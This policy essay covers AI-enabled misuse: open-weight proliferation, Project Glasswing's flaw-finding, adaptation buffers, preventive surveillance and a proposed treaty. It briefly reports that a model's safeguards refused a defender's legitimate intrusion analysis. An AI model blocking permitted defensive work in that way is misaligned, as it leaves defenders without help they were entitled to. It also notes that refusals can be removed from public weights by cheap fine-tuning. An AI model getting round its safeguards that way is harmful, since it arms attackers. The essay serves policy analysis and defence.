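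American policy is instead moving towards more openness. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The United States also cannot easily keep Chinese models out. It could restrict which models government agencies and their suppliers use, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in comments reposted on Slashdot, that banning Chinese models altogether is ultimately impossible.

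Beijing could gain more time than Washington by acting alone. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but evidently hasn't considered the risk of recent models unacceptable. Open releases spread Chinese technology, attract investors and undercut expensive American rivals. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve all their customers, because others can run the models on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore have given Chinese developers another reason to publish.

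Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. A serious AI-enabled attack on Chinese interests might change it. The concern about malicious code in the October draft suggests that officials are already thinking about this danger.

The United States can also slow Chinese releases without Beijing's agreement by making its own models harder to copy. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends penalties for companies that train on American models' outputs (distillation) without permission. If distillation accounts for much of the improvement in Chinese models' hacking abilities, penalties could lengthen the time before a new ability becomes public. They would not keep it private permanently, because Chinese developers could still learn from published research and their own experiments.

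## How can defenders use the time before an ability spreads?

Withholding a model's weights usually delays the spread of an ability without preventing it, so the benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. Toner proposes building policy around this period, called the adaptation buffer. It starts when an ability first appears in a frontier model and ends when the ability is widely available.

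### Toner's case for preparing

Toner agrees with advocates of restricting AI that advanced models could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that society isn't ready to stop them. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep such models from the public indefinitely.

She expects a permanent ban to damage freedom and still fail, because a fixed level of ability, such as enough biology knowledge to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She estimates that an ability requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

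Toner treats an ability's first appearance as a warning of what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. She suggests defending against hacking by preparing the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For pathogens, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing drugs and vaccines that work on many diseases, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. Many of these measures don't involve AI. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers them only as a sketch.

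She doesn't promise this will be enough. Several new dangers could arrive at once, or the necessary changes could be too hard to make in time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) helps defenders work out what to prepare by describing a chain of events in which a developer builds an ability, the ability reaches users, someone uses it harmfully, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Limits on chips and model releases act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes those steps will happen and tries to reduce the harm that follows.

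Defenders can use the time before an ability spreads to prepare three kinds of measures. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of targeted phishing. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise suspicious emails, and keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a thief who gets in.

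The same approach works for voice cloning. Suppose a criminal copies a finance director's voice from a public video, then phones an employee and asks for an urgent payment. The expected yearly loss from such calls is

$$\text{loss} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{loss per success}.$$

The table uses invented numbers for a group of companies and adds one measure at a time.

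| Measures in place | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| Avoid: take direct phone numbers off websites | 800 | 5% | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Defend: also call back on a known number before paying | 800 | 1% | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Remedy: also hold large payments for a day so that banks can recall them | 800 | 1% | $25,000 | $200,000 |

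None of these measures requires anyone to detect that the voice is fake or know which model made it, so they work just as well against a model on a private computer as against a monitored service. Criminals would adapt, perhaps by hijacking the number the employee calls back, which would probably make the real savings smaller.

AI can help with defence too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attacker who took over a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer.

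### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was the first large attempt to use an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The organisations included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Ee and Kraprayoon note in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that they had proposed a similar coalition a year earlier. The idea was to start with organisations whose software many others rely on, because one repair can protect all its users. The project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

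Within the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found the 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier, which they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

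Outsiders can follow only the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The table gives the totals for 2 November from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
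| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and about one in sixty of everything the models had flagged.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Neither total includes repairs that partners made to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271, so Glasswing has led to more fixes than either total shows, but nobody outside the project can tell how many more. The security expert Bruce Schneier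 complained about this secrecy after Anthropic's first progress report (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

The number of flaws found also exaggerates the danger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos. After hours of checking, he found that only one was real, and its severity was low. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

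This buffer lasted less than five months, ending when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. During that time, the American government temporarily banned Mythos for part of June.

Five months is long enough to deal with a single flaw, which takes about two months. In May, maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw that Mythos had found. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to update.

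The main problem is the backlog of reported flaws. Anthropic's count of fixed flaws rose from 421 in early September to 629 in early November, or about 26 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them. This estimate overstates the danger because some reports are wrong, repeat others or concern trivial flaws, but it also leaves out the flaws the models are still finding.

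### Why fixing takes longer than finding

A model can search thousands of programs for flaws at once, but someone who understands each program has to check that the flaw is real and that the fix breaks nothing else. A faulty update can do serious damage, as in 2024, when one from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and disrupted airports.

Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Anthropic now scans projects whose maintainers volunteer for it. At their request, it has sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Companies that repair their own code can work faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

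Anthropic has since put more effort into repair. In August it began offering Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside security products that return only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), this gives users the defensive benefit without letting them ask the model for an exploit. The company also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

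Installing a finished patch takes time too. A hospital has to test an update against its other equipment and find a time when it can safely switch machines off. A water company faces similar constraints with the computers that run its pumps. Ee and Kraprayoon call such places "trailing-edge organizations". They run old systems, spend too little on security and can't match what banks pay specialists.

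Until now, a shortage of skilled attackers has partly protected less valuable targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that sophisticated attacks took so much expert labour that criminals saved them for valuable targets. If one attempt in a thousand earns $20,000, the average attempt earns $20. An attempt that takes $500 of a specialist's time therefore loses money on average, but one that costs $10 in computing makes a profit, which makes even a small clinic worth attacking.

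Old devices are the hardest to protect, because the manufacturer may have stopped writing updates and some flaws are in the hardware. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that processors with the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown can stay in service for decades. Owners can still disconnect old devices from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep backups and spare equipment. These steps also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

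Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to run a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Their programme would start with energy, water, transport and communications, along with the software these sectors share. It would then turn AI models into tools that organisations in these sectors can use, and send engineers to install them. Giving a hospital access to Mythos would achieve much less if nobody there had time to use it. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair security flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals for testing.

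### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

Kapoor and Narayanan make the political case for this approach in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Resilience relies on many defences in different places, so it doesn't collapse when one fails, and it works whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

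Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with "extraordinary" interventions, which restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, put the burden on companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They don't rule out every restriction. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, but fear that a government trying to stop abilities from spreading would keep asking for more power.

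Their main precedent is the automated tools that programmers have used for years to find software flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes. They search on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

This precedent is weaker for models like Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A fuzzer finds a crash, but turning that crash into a working attack used to take an expert. The new models can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers bringing down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

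They say governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and they think the American federal government is bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone, and it feels fair because those companies created the risk.

This admission weakens their case. If governments won't pay for resilience, comparing well-run resilience with badly run restrictions is misleading, and governments have a reason to use restrictions to delay the spread of an ability while they improve. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would make the eventual damage worse if governments relied on them and neglected everything else.

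Researchers increasingly support preparation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes societal resilience one of its four main areas because efforts to prevent harm have not been enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that preparation should reinforce, not replace, efforts to govern AI at its source.

### Who gains more depends on the field

The offence-defence balance describes whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more. In software, both sides can use the same model to search the same code. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders have some advantages, since they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it.

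Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026) summarises an argument by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who warns that defenders may not be able to afford to use the best models on everything they own, while an attacker needs to search only part of it. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per program, a company that uses 500 programs would spend $500,000 to search them all, but an attacker can pick one and search it for $1,000. When 10,000 companies use the same program, however, one search and one repair can protect all of them. AI should therefore favour defenders most in popular software and least in programs that only one organisation uses.

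Restrictions on AI models can favour attackers by blocking defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion mentioned earlier, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its requests, so it turned to Chinese open-weight models, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. Approving defenders before an emergency would avoid some of these refusals. The same article predicts that attackers will gain in the short term, while many organisations are slow to adopt AI, and that defenders will gain in the long term.

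Defenders have much less reason for optimism in biology. Programmers can write a patch in days and send it to every user at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through human trials, and then factories must make billions of doses. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, by far the fastest ever. AI may shorten the design stage, but researchers still have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill. Masks need no new research, yet many countries ran short of them in 2020 because factories couldn't expand fast enough.

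### When warning is not enough

Some abilities may favour attackers no matter how early defenders are warned. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that future progress may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous ability, and that biological threats will be as deadly in 2035 as they are now.

Early detection is one reply. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means that health services start with an eighth as many cases:

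$$2^{12/4} = 8.$$

Governments can also stockpile good masks and protective suits, which work against airborne pathogens that nobody has seen before, so they don't have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose. Police can look for people who acquire dangerous materials or recruit accomplices, even if they can't see what those people ask a model. An attacker still has to get past physical chokepoints such as DNA screening.

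Each of these defences has gaps. Lone attackers may tell nobody about their plans, and a pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms could infect many people before doctors notice. Together, the defences would make an attack harder to carry out and less deadly, but they couldn't eliminate the risk. When one successful attack could kill millions, the case for also withholding the ability for as long as possible is much stronger.

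### What is a buffer of a few months worth?

How much the lag of four to seven months in hacking ability helps defenders depends on how long each defence takes. Let *R* be the time needed to put a defence in place, *L* the lag, and *W* how long before the ability's first appearance defenders start work. The time for which people remain exposed after the ability spreads is

$$U = \max(0,\ R - (W + L)).$$

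The table applies this to a lag of five months. The two-month figure comes from the patching times above, and the other two are invented.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposed if work starts when the ability appears | Exposed if work starts six months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and update one program | 2 months | None | None |
| Build a stockpile of protective equipment | 18 months | 13 months | 7 months |
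| Replace a hospital's old devices | 10 years | 9 years 7 months | 9 years 1 month |

Six more months would make the biggest difference to the stockpile. The extra time would hardly help the hospital, which needs some other protection in the meantime, and a single program doesn't need it. In practice, the extra months would also help maintainers work through their queue of flaws.

Defenders have more time to prepare for models that run at home than for models on rented servers. An ability like Mythos Preview's was available on rented servers within five months, so criminals willing to rent one can already use it. The ability could reach gaming graphics cards around spring 2027 if the model size needed for hacking falls tenfold a year, or around spring 2028 if it takes the couple of years that Toner estimates. Defenders would therefore have one to two years before anyone with a gaming computer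 could use it without leaving a record with a hosting company.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to add limited friction, such as by keeping the most advanced models private for a while. This increases the lag, *L*, but Ee and Kraprayoon note that it also delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities before they appear, which increases the warning time, *W*. In the formula, six months of extra warning lengthen the buffer as much as six months of extra lag. Forecasting takes nothing away from legitimate users, though a government may hesitate to spend money on a prediction that could be wrong.

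Developers could also tie the length of a delay to the progress of defences. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how well a society can absorb harm, so the same model might be safe to release in one place and too dangerous in another. But weights don't stay in one country, so a developer that applied this idea would have to consider the least prepared places the model might reach, or accept that people there would bear more of the risk.

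Early warning helps only if governments act on it. In April 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving such help. The stricter American rules on DNA orders take full effect in October 2027, two and a half years after Toner's assessment.

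## Would lasting prevention need global enforcement or surveillance?

Controls on chips and model releases mostly delay criminals' access to dangerous abilities. To prevent access permanently, governments would have to stop every developer able to build a model with such an ability from publishing it or losing control of it, and the number of such developers grows as training gets cheaper. Suppose the aim is a 90 per cent chance of no release in 20 years. If five developers have the ability, each can have at most about a one in 950 chance of releasing it in a given year. If 500 have it, the limit is about one in 95,000. Governments would therefore have to keep the number of capable developers very small or watch all of them closely.

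### Proliferation by default

*AI and Cheap Weapons* and its sequel call this problem "proliferation by default". Unless governments intervene, the price of an AI that can help design weapons will fall until terrorists can afford one. More companies will also hold such models, and a thief needs to steal from only the least secure one. Secrecy and export controls slow this down, but other developers eventually find the same methods and build their own chips. The series concludes that a permanent solution requires action against anyone who refuses to cooperate.

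It expresses the hope that the United States and China would enforce the rules together, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. A related post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, describes a scenario in which the two governments nationalise the first companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. They might then take over the supply of AI chips and stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. The public could still use AI once the governments had restricted its dangerous abilities. For example, a medical model could design new drugs but not help with a bioweapon.

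According to the post, defences alone probably would not work, because an attacker can look for the weakest one. Releasing two pathogens at once is much cheaper than preparing a country for two pandemics. The post also warns that enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective the longer governments let dangerous AI spread.

The precedent is the American and Soviet effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which relied on the scarcity of a material needed to build them. A similar deal on AI would require Beijing to stop open releases that currently serve its interests. It would also come too late for abilities already public, such as GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits.

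### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis makes a similar argument about technology in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes partly to luck, and inventions can't be un-invented. His main example is "easy nukes", the imaginary bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Before physicists understood nuclear fission, they could not have known that a real bomb would need material so hard to produce.

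The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few want destruction.

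Bostrom defines devastation as killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. Fraud and ordinary hacking fall far below this threshold, so among the misuses feared from AI on home computers, an engineered pathogen is the most plausible way to reach it.

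Bostrom considers four remedies. The first two are restricting dangerous lines of research and reducing the number of people who want to cause mass harm, but he doubts that either would be reliable enough. The third is preventive policing good enough to catch nearly everyone who plans an attack. An extreme version is his "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and human officers respond to suspicious behaviour. The fourth is effective global governance, because a pathogen released in one badly policed country could kill people everywhere.

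Bostrom thinks the hypothesis gives governments a reason to develop stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't say they should build the panopticon now. He thinks they must weigh that reason against the dangers, such as the risk that a tyrant could take control of a surveillance system kept in reserve for emergencies.

### Objections to preventive policing

Such a system would make many mistakes. If it monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged each person once every million days on average, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day. Police could investigate them all, but many innocent people would face searches or arrest, and a less accurate system would produce far more false alarms.

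Officials could also use surveillance against journalists, political opponents or former partners. Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and power, is less worried. He cites the scientist Michael Nielsen, who observed that technology companies already know enough to ruin the lives of most of their users, yet their staff rarely abuse that knowledge. That is reasonable evidence about companies that answer to courts, newspapers and competitors, but a world surveillance agency might answer to none of these.

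A tyranny with these powers might also never end. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that totalitarian governments weaken partly because their leaders and citizens can see freer and richer countries abroad. A world government would have no such rivals, and its police could find dissidents before they organised.

Finally, there may be no black ball in the urn. The fact that none has been drawn so far is weak evidence for this, since the most dangerous inventions may need technology that nobody has yet. However, defensive inventions may arrive first. Mirror life is one candidate for a black ball. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes it as bacteria built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had once been interested in making such bacteria, warned against creating them. They were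 asking a small research field to give up one goal, which is closer to Bostrom's first remedy than to mass surveillance, but their warning can't bind someone determined to pursue that goal.

### A treaty to halt more powerful AI

The most detailed proposal for global enforcement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. Its main purpose is to prevent an AI that humans can't control, which the researchers think could kill everyone. They regard reduced misuse by criminals and terrorists as an additional benefit.

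They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft therefore puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition that aims to include every country. Both countries would have a veto over its decisions.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
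|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| Holding connected chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

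The ban on new models would start at a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger groups of chips, and could demand to inspect a suspected site within 24 hours. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first, and if those failed, the coalition could disrupt their AI projects by other means. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a military alliance between former enemies against a common threat.

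The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing work in its most severe category would be illegal. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they work, and whistleblowers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them could test a new idea on ordinary computers.

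Home computers are mostly exempt because they have far less computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Matching the speed of those chips would take roughly 80 of the gaming cards assumed earlier. Anyone could still do small training runs without permission. Scher and colleagues also accept that they can't stop people from using weights that are already public. Someone could still download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals, because this fine-tuning takes far less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

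The treaty would mainly prevent anyone from adding stronger models to those already available. The aim is for governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to control inference, which would require much more intrusive measures.

### Would the treaty hold as methods improve?

Scher and colleagues write that home computers "would eventually become dangerous" if training methods kept improving about threefold a year. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines, and they consider it morally undesirable to try, so they want to restrict research.

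The table shows how much depends on that restriction. It assumes that a dangerous ability needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today and that chips don't improve. Sixteen H100s can supply about 5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, and the gaming card about 2.5×10<sup>21</sup>. To train the ability in a year, methods would have to improve 200-fold for the H100s and 40,000-fold for the gaming card.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years until 16 unmonitored H100s are enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
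|---|---|---|
| 3 (the treaty's figure) | 5 | 10 |
| 2.1 (from experiments) | 7 | 14 |
| 1.2 (a research ban that mostly works) | 29 | 58 |
| 1.05 (a nearly perfect ban) | 109 | 217 |

Without the research ban, the treaty would keep people from training an AI with this ability at home for years, but not for generations. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, unlike data centres with 10,000 chips.

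One breakthrough could also remove much of the safety margin. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another breakthrough of that size would shorten the waits in the 1.2 row by about 11 years. A few people working in secret might make it, and the coalition might not notice until somebody used it. AI agents could also help them run experiments, although the agents described earlier were poor at inventing methods.

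The treaty looks strongest against large companies, because inspectors can find their data centres and staff. To stop a small group of skilled people, it relies on discouraging most researchers and on somebody reporting the rest. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist.

### What Washington and Beijing could share

Governments could cooperate against criminals and terrorists without halting AI development. Kyle Chan proposes three steps for the United States and China in *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for models, so that attackers couldn't switch to whichever country's models had weaker safeguards. They could exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples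 of their prompts. They could also set up an emergency hotline, which would help if a criminal group disguised an attack on one country as coming from the other.

The guidelines and the exchange of prompts would do little about models run at home. A hotline doesn't depend on where the model runs, and police could still share evidence from seized computers or purchases of dangerous materials. None of the essays proposes that the two governments stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models, the step that would matter most for models run on home computers.

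The other contributors broadly support Chan but see obstacles. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, and doubts that these steps will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to start with narrow problems such as AI-assisted hacking, and warns that broad restrictions could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks an agreement between two countries would leave attackers free to use the least regulated systems elsewhere, and suggests extending it through the United Nations. Zheng adds that the first official US-Chinese dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive.

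Sharing information also raises a difficulty because Washington and Beijing disagree about who counts as an extremist, and Washington would have reason to fear that Beijing might use a list of suspicious users against dissidents. The essays mostly leave this problem aside.

The US and China resumed official talks in 2026. After a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In its account of the talks, China said the two countries could jointly prevent AI's misuse (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that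 humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

An incident channel is close to Chan's third proposal. The announcements contained no shared limits on models and no commitment about open weights.

### What each option asks of ordinary people

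| Option | Home computers | Publishing research | Who controls the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing defences | No monitoring | Few new limits | Companies first, then many others |
| Chan's three proposals | No monitoring | No new limits | Companies, under some shared rules |
| MIRI's treaty | No monitoring unless methods improve too far | Bans on some AI research | Nobody may build stronger AI, and two governments control the exceptions |
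| Joint US-Chinese monopoly | More intrusive the later it starts | Probably strict limits | Two governments |
| Bostrom's panopticon | Constant monitoring of everyone | Whatever the authorities allow | Whoever runs the system |

Limits on research would affect few people directly, but they would be hard to reconcile with free speech. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. AI research is much harder to separate from ordinary science than nuclear weapons research is, because a more efficient training method makes a hospital's model cheaper to train as well as a dangerous one.

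Sources disagree more sharply about concentrated power. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that most people might do well even if a handful controlled superintelligence, because AI could make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. A commenter objects that rulers also enjoy dominating others, and that comfort doesn't last for people who have no power to defend it. The commenter believes that ordinary people gained political rights partly because firearms made them dangerous to their rulers, and therefore welcomes cheap weapons that let small groups hurt the powerful. The warning about unchecked governments is serious, but a pathogen is a poor defence against them because it kills indiscriminately.

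Scher and colleagues respond to similar fears by arguing that the current course is worse. They expect that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people will hold power. This argument depends on superintelligence being achievable soon, so it gives much less support to strict global controls meant only to stop criminals from misusing weaker models.

### Liberty before and after an attack

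Many opponents of surveillance think it would be worse than the risk it is meant to reduce. An attack with AI may never happen, or may kill far fewer people than Bostrom imagines, but everyone would lose privacy immediately. The surveillance powers would also remain after the officials who promised to use them carefully had left office.

A counterargument is that a mass-casualty attack would bring harsher measures anyway. The United States passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. An official oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the country. Politicians might be just as quick to demand monitoring of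 private machines after an attack planned with a model on a home computer, whether or not the monitoring would work.

This history supports taking some precautions early, but only cheap ones. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a mass-casualty attack without a precaution, $p_1$ the chance with it, and *h* the chance that an attack leads to harsh measures. Judged by its effect on liberty alone, the precaution is worthwhile if

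$$L_p < (p_0 - p_1) \times h \times L_h,$$

where $L_p$ is the liberty people lose to the precaution and $L_h$ is what they would lose to the harsh measures. Suppose that a precaution cuts the chance of an attack over 20 years from 20 to 10 per cent, and that 80 per cent of attacks would lead to harsh measures. It would then be worthwhile if it cost less than 8 per cent as much liberty as those measures. Screening DNA orders would easily pass this test if it worked that well. Monitoring every home computer would fail, because it is itself one of the harsh measures people want to avoid.

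Precautions are also worth taking because they save lives, and this could justify a larger loss of liberty if the threat were a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions. Governments could also agree in advance on how they would respond to an attack, with court oversight and expiry dates for any new powers. Legislators would probably write better limits before an attack than in the weeks after one.
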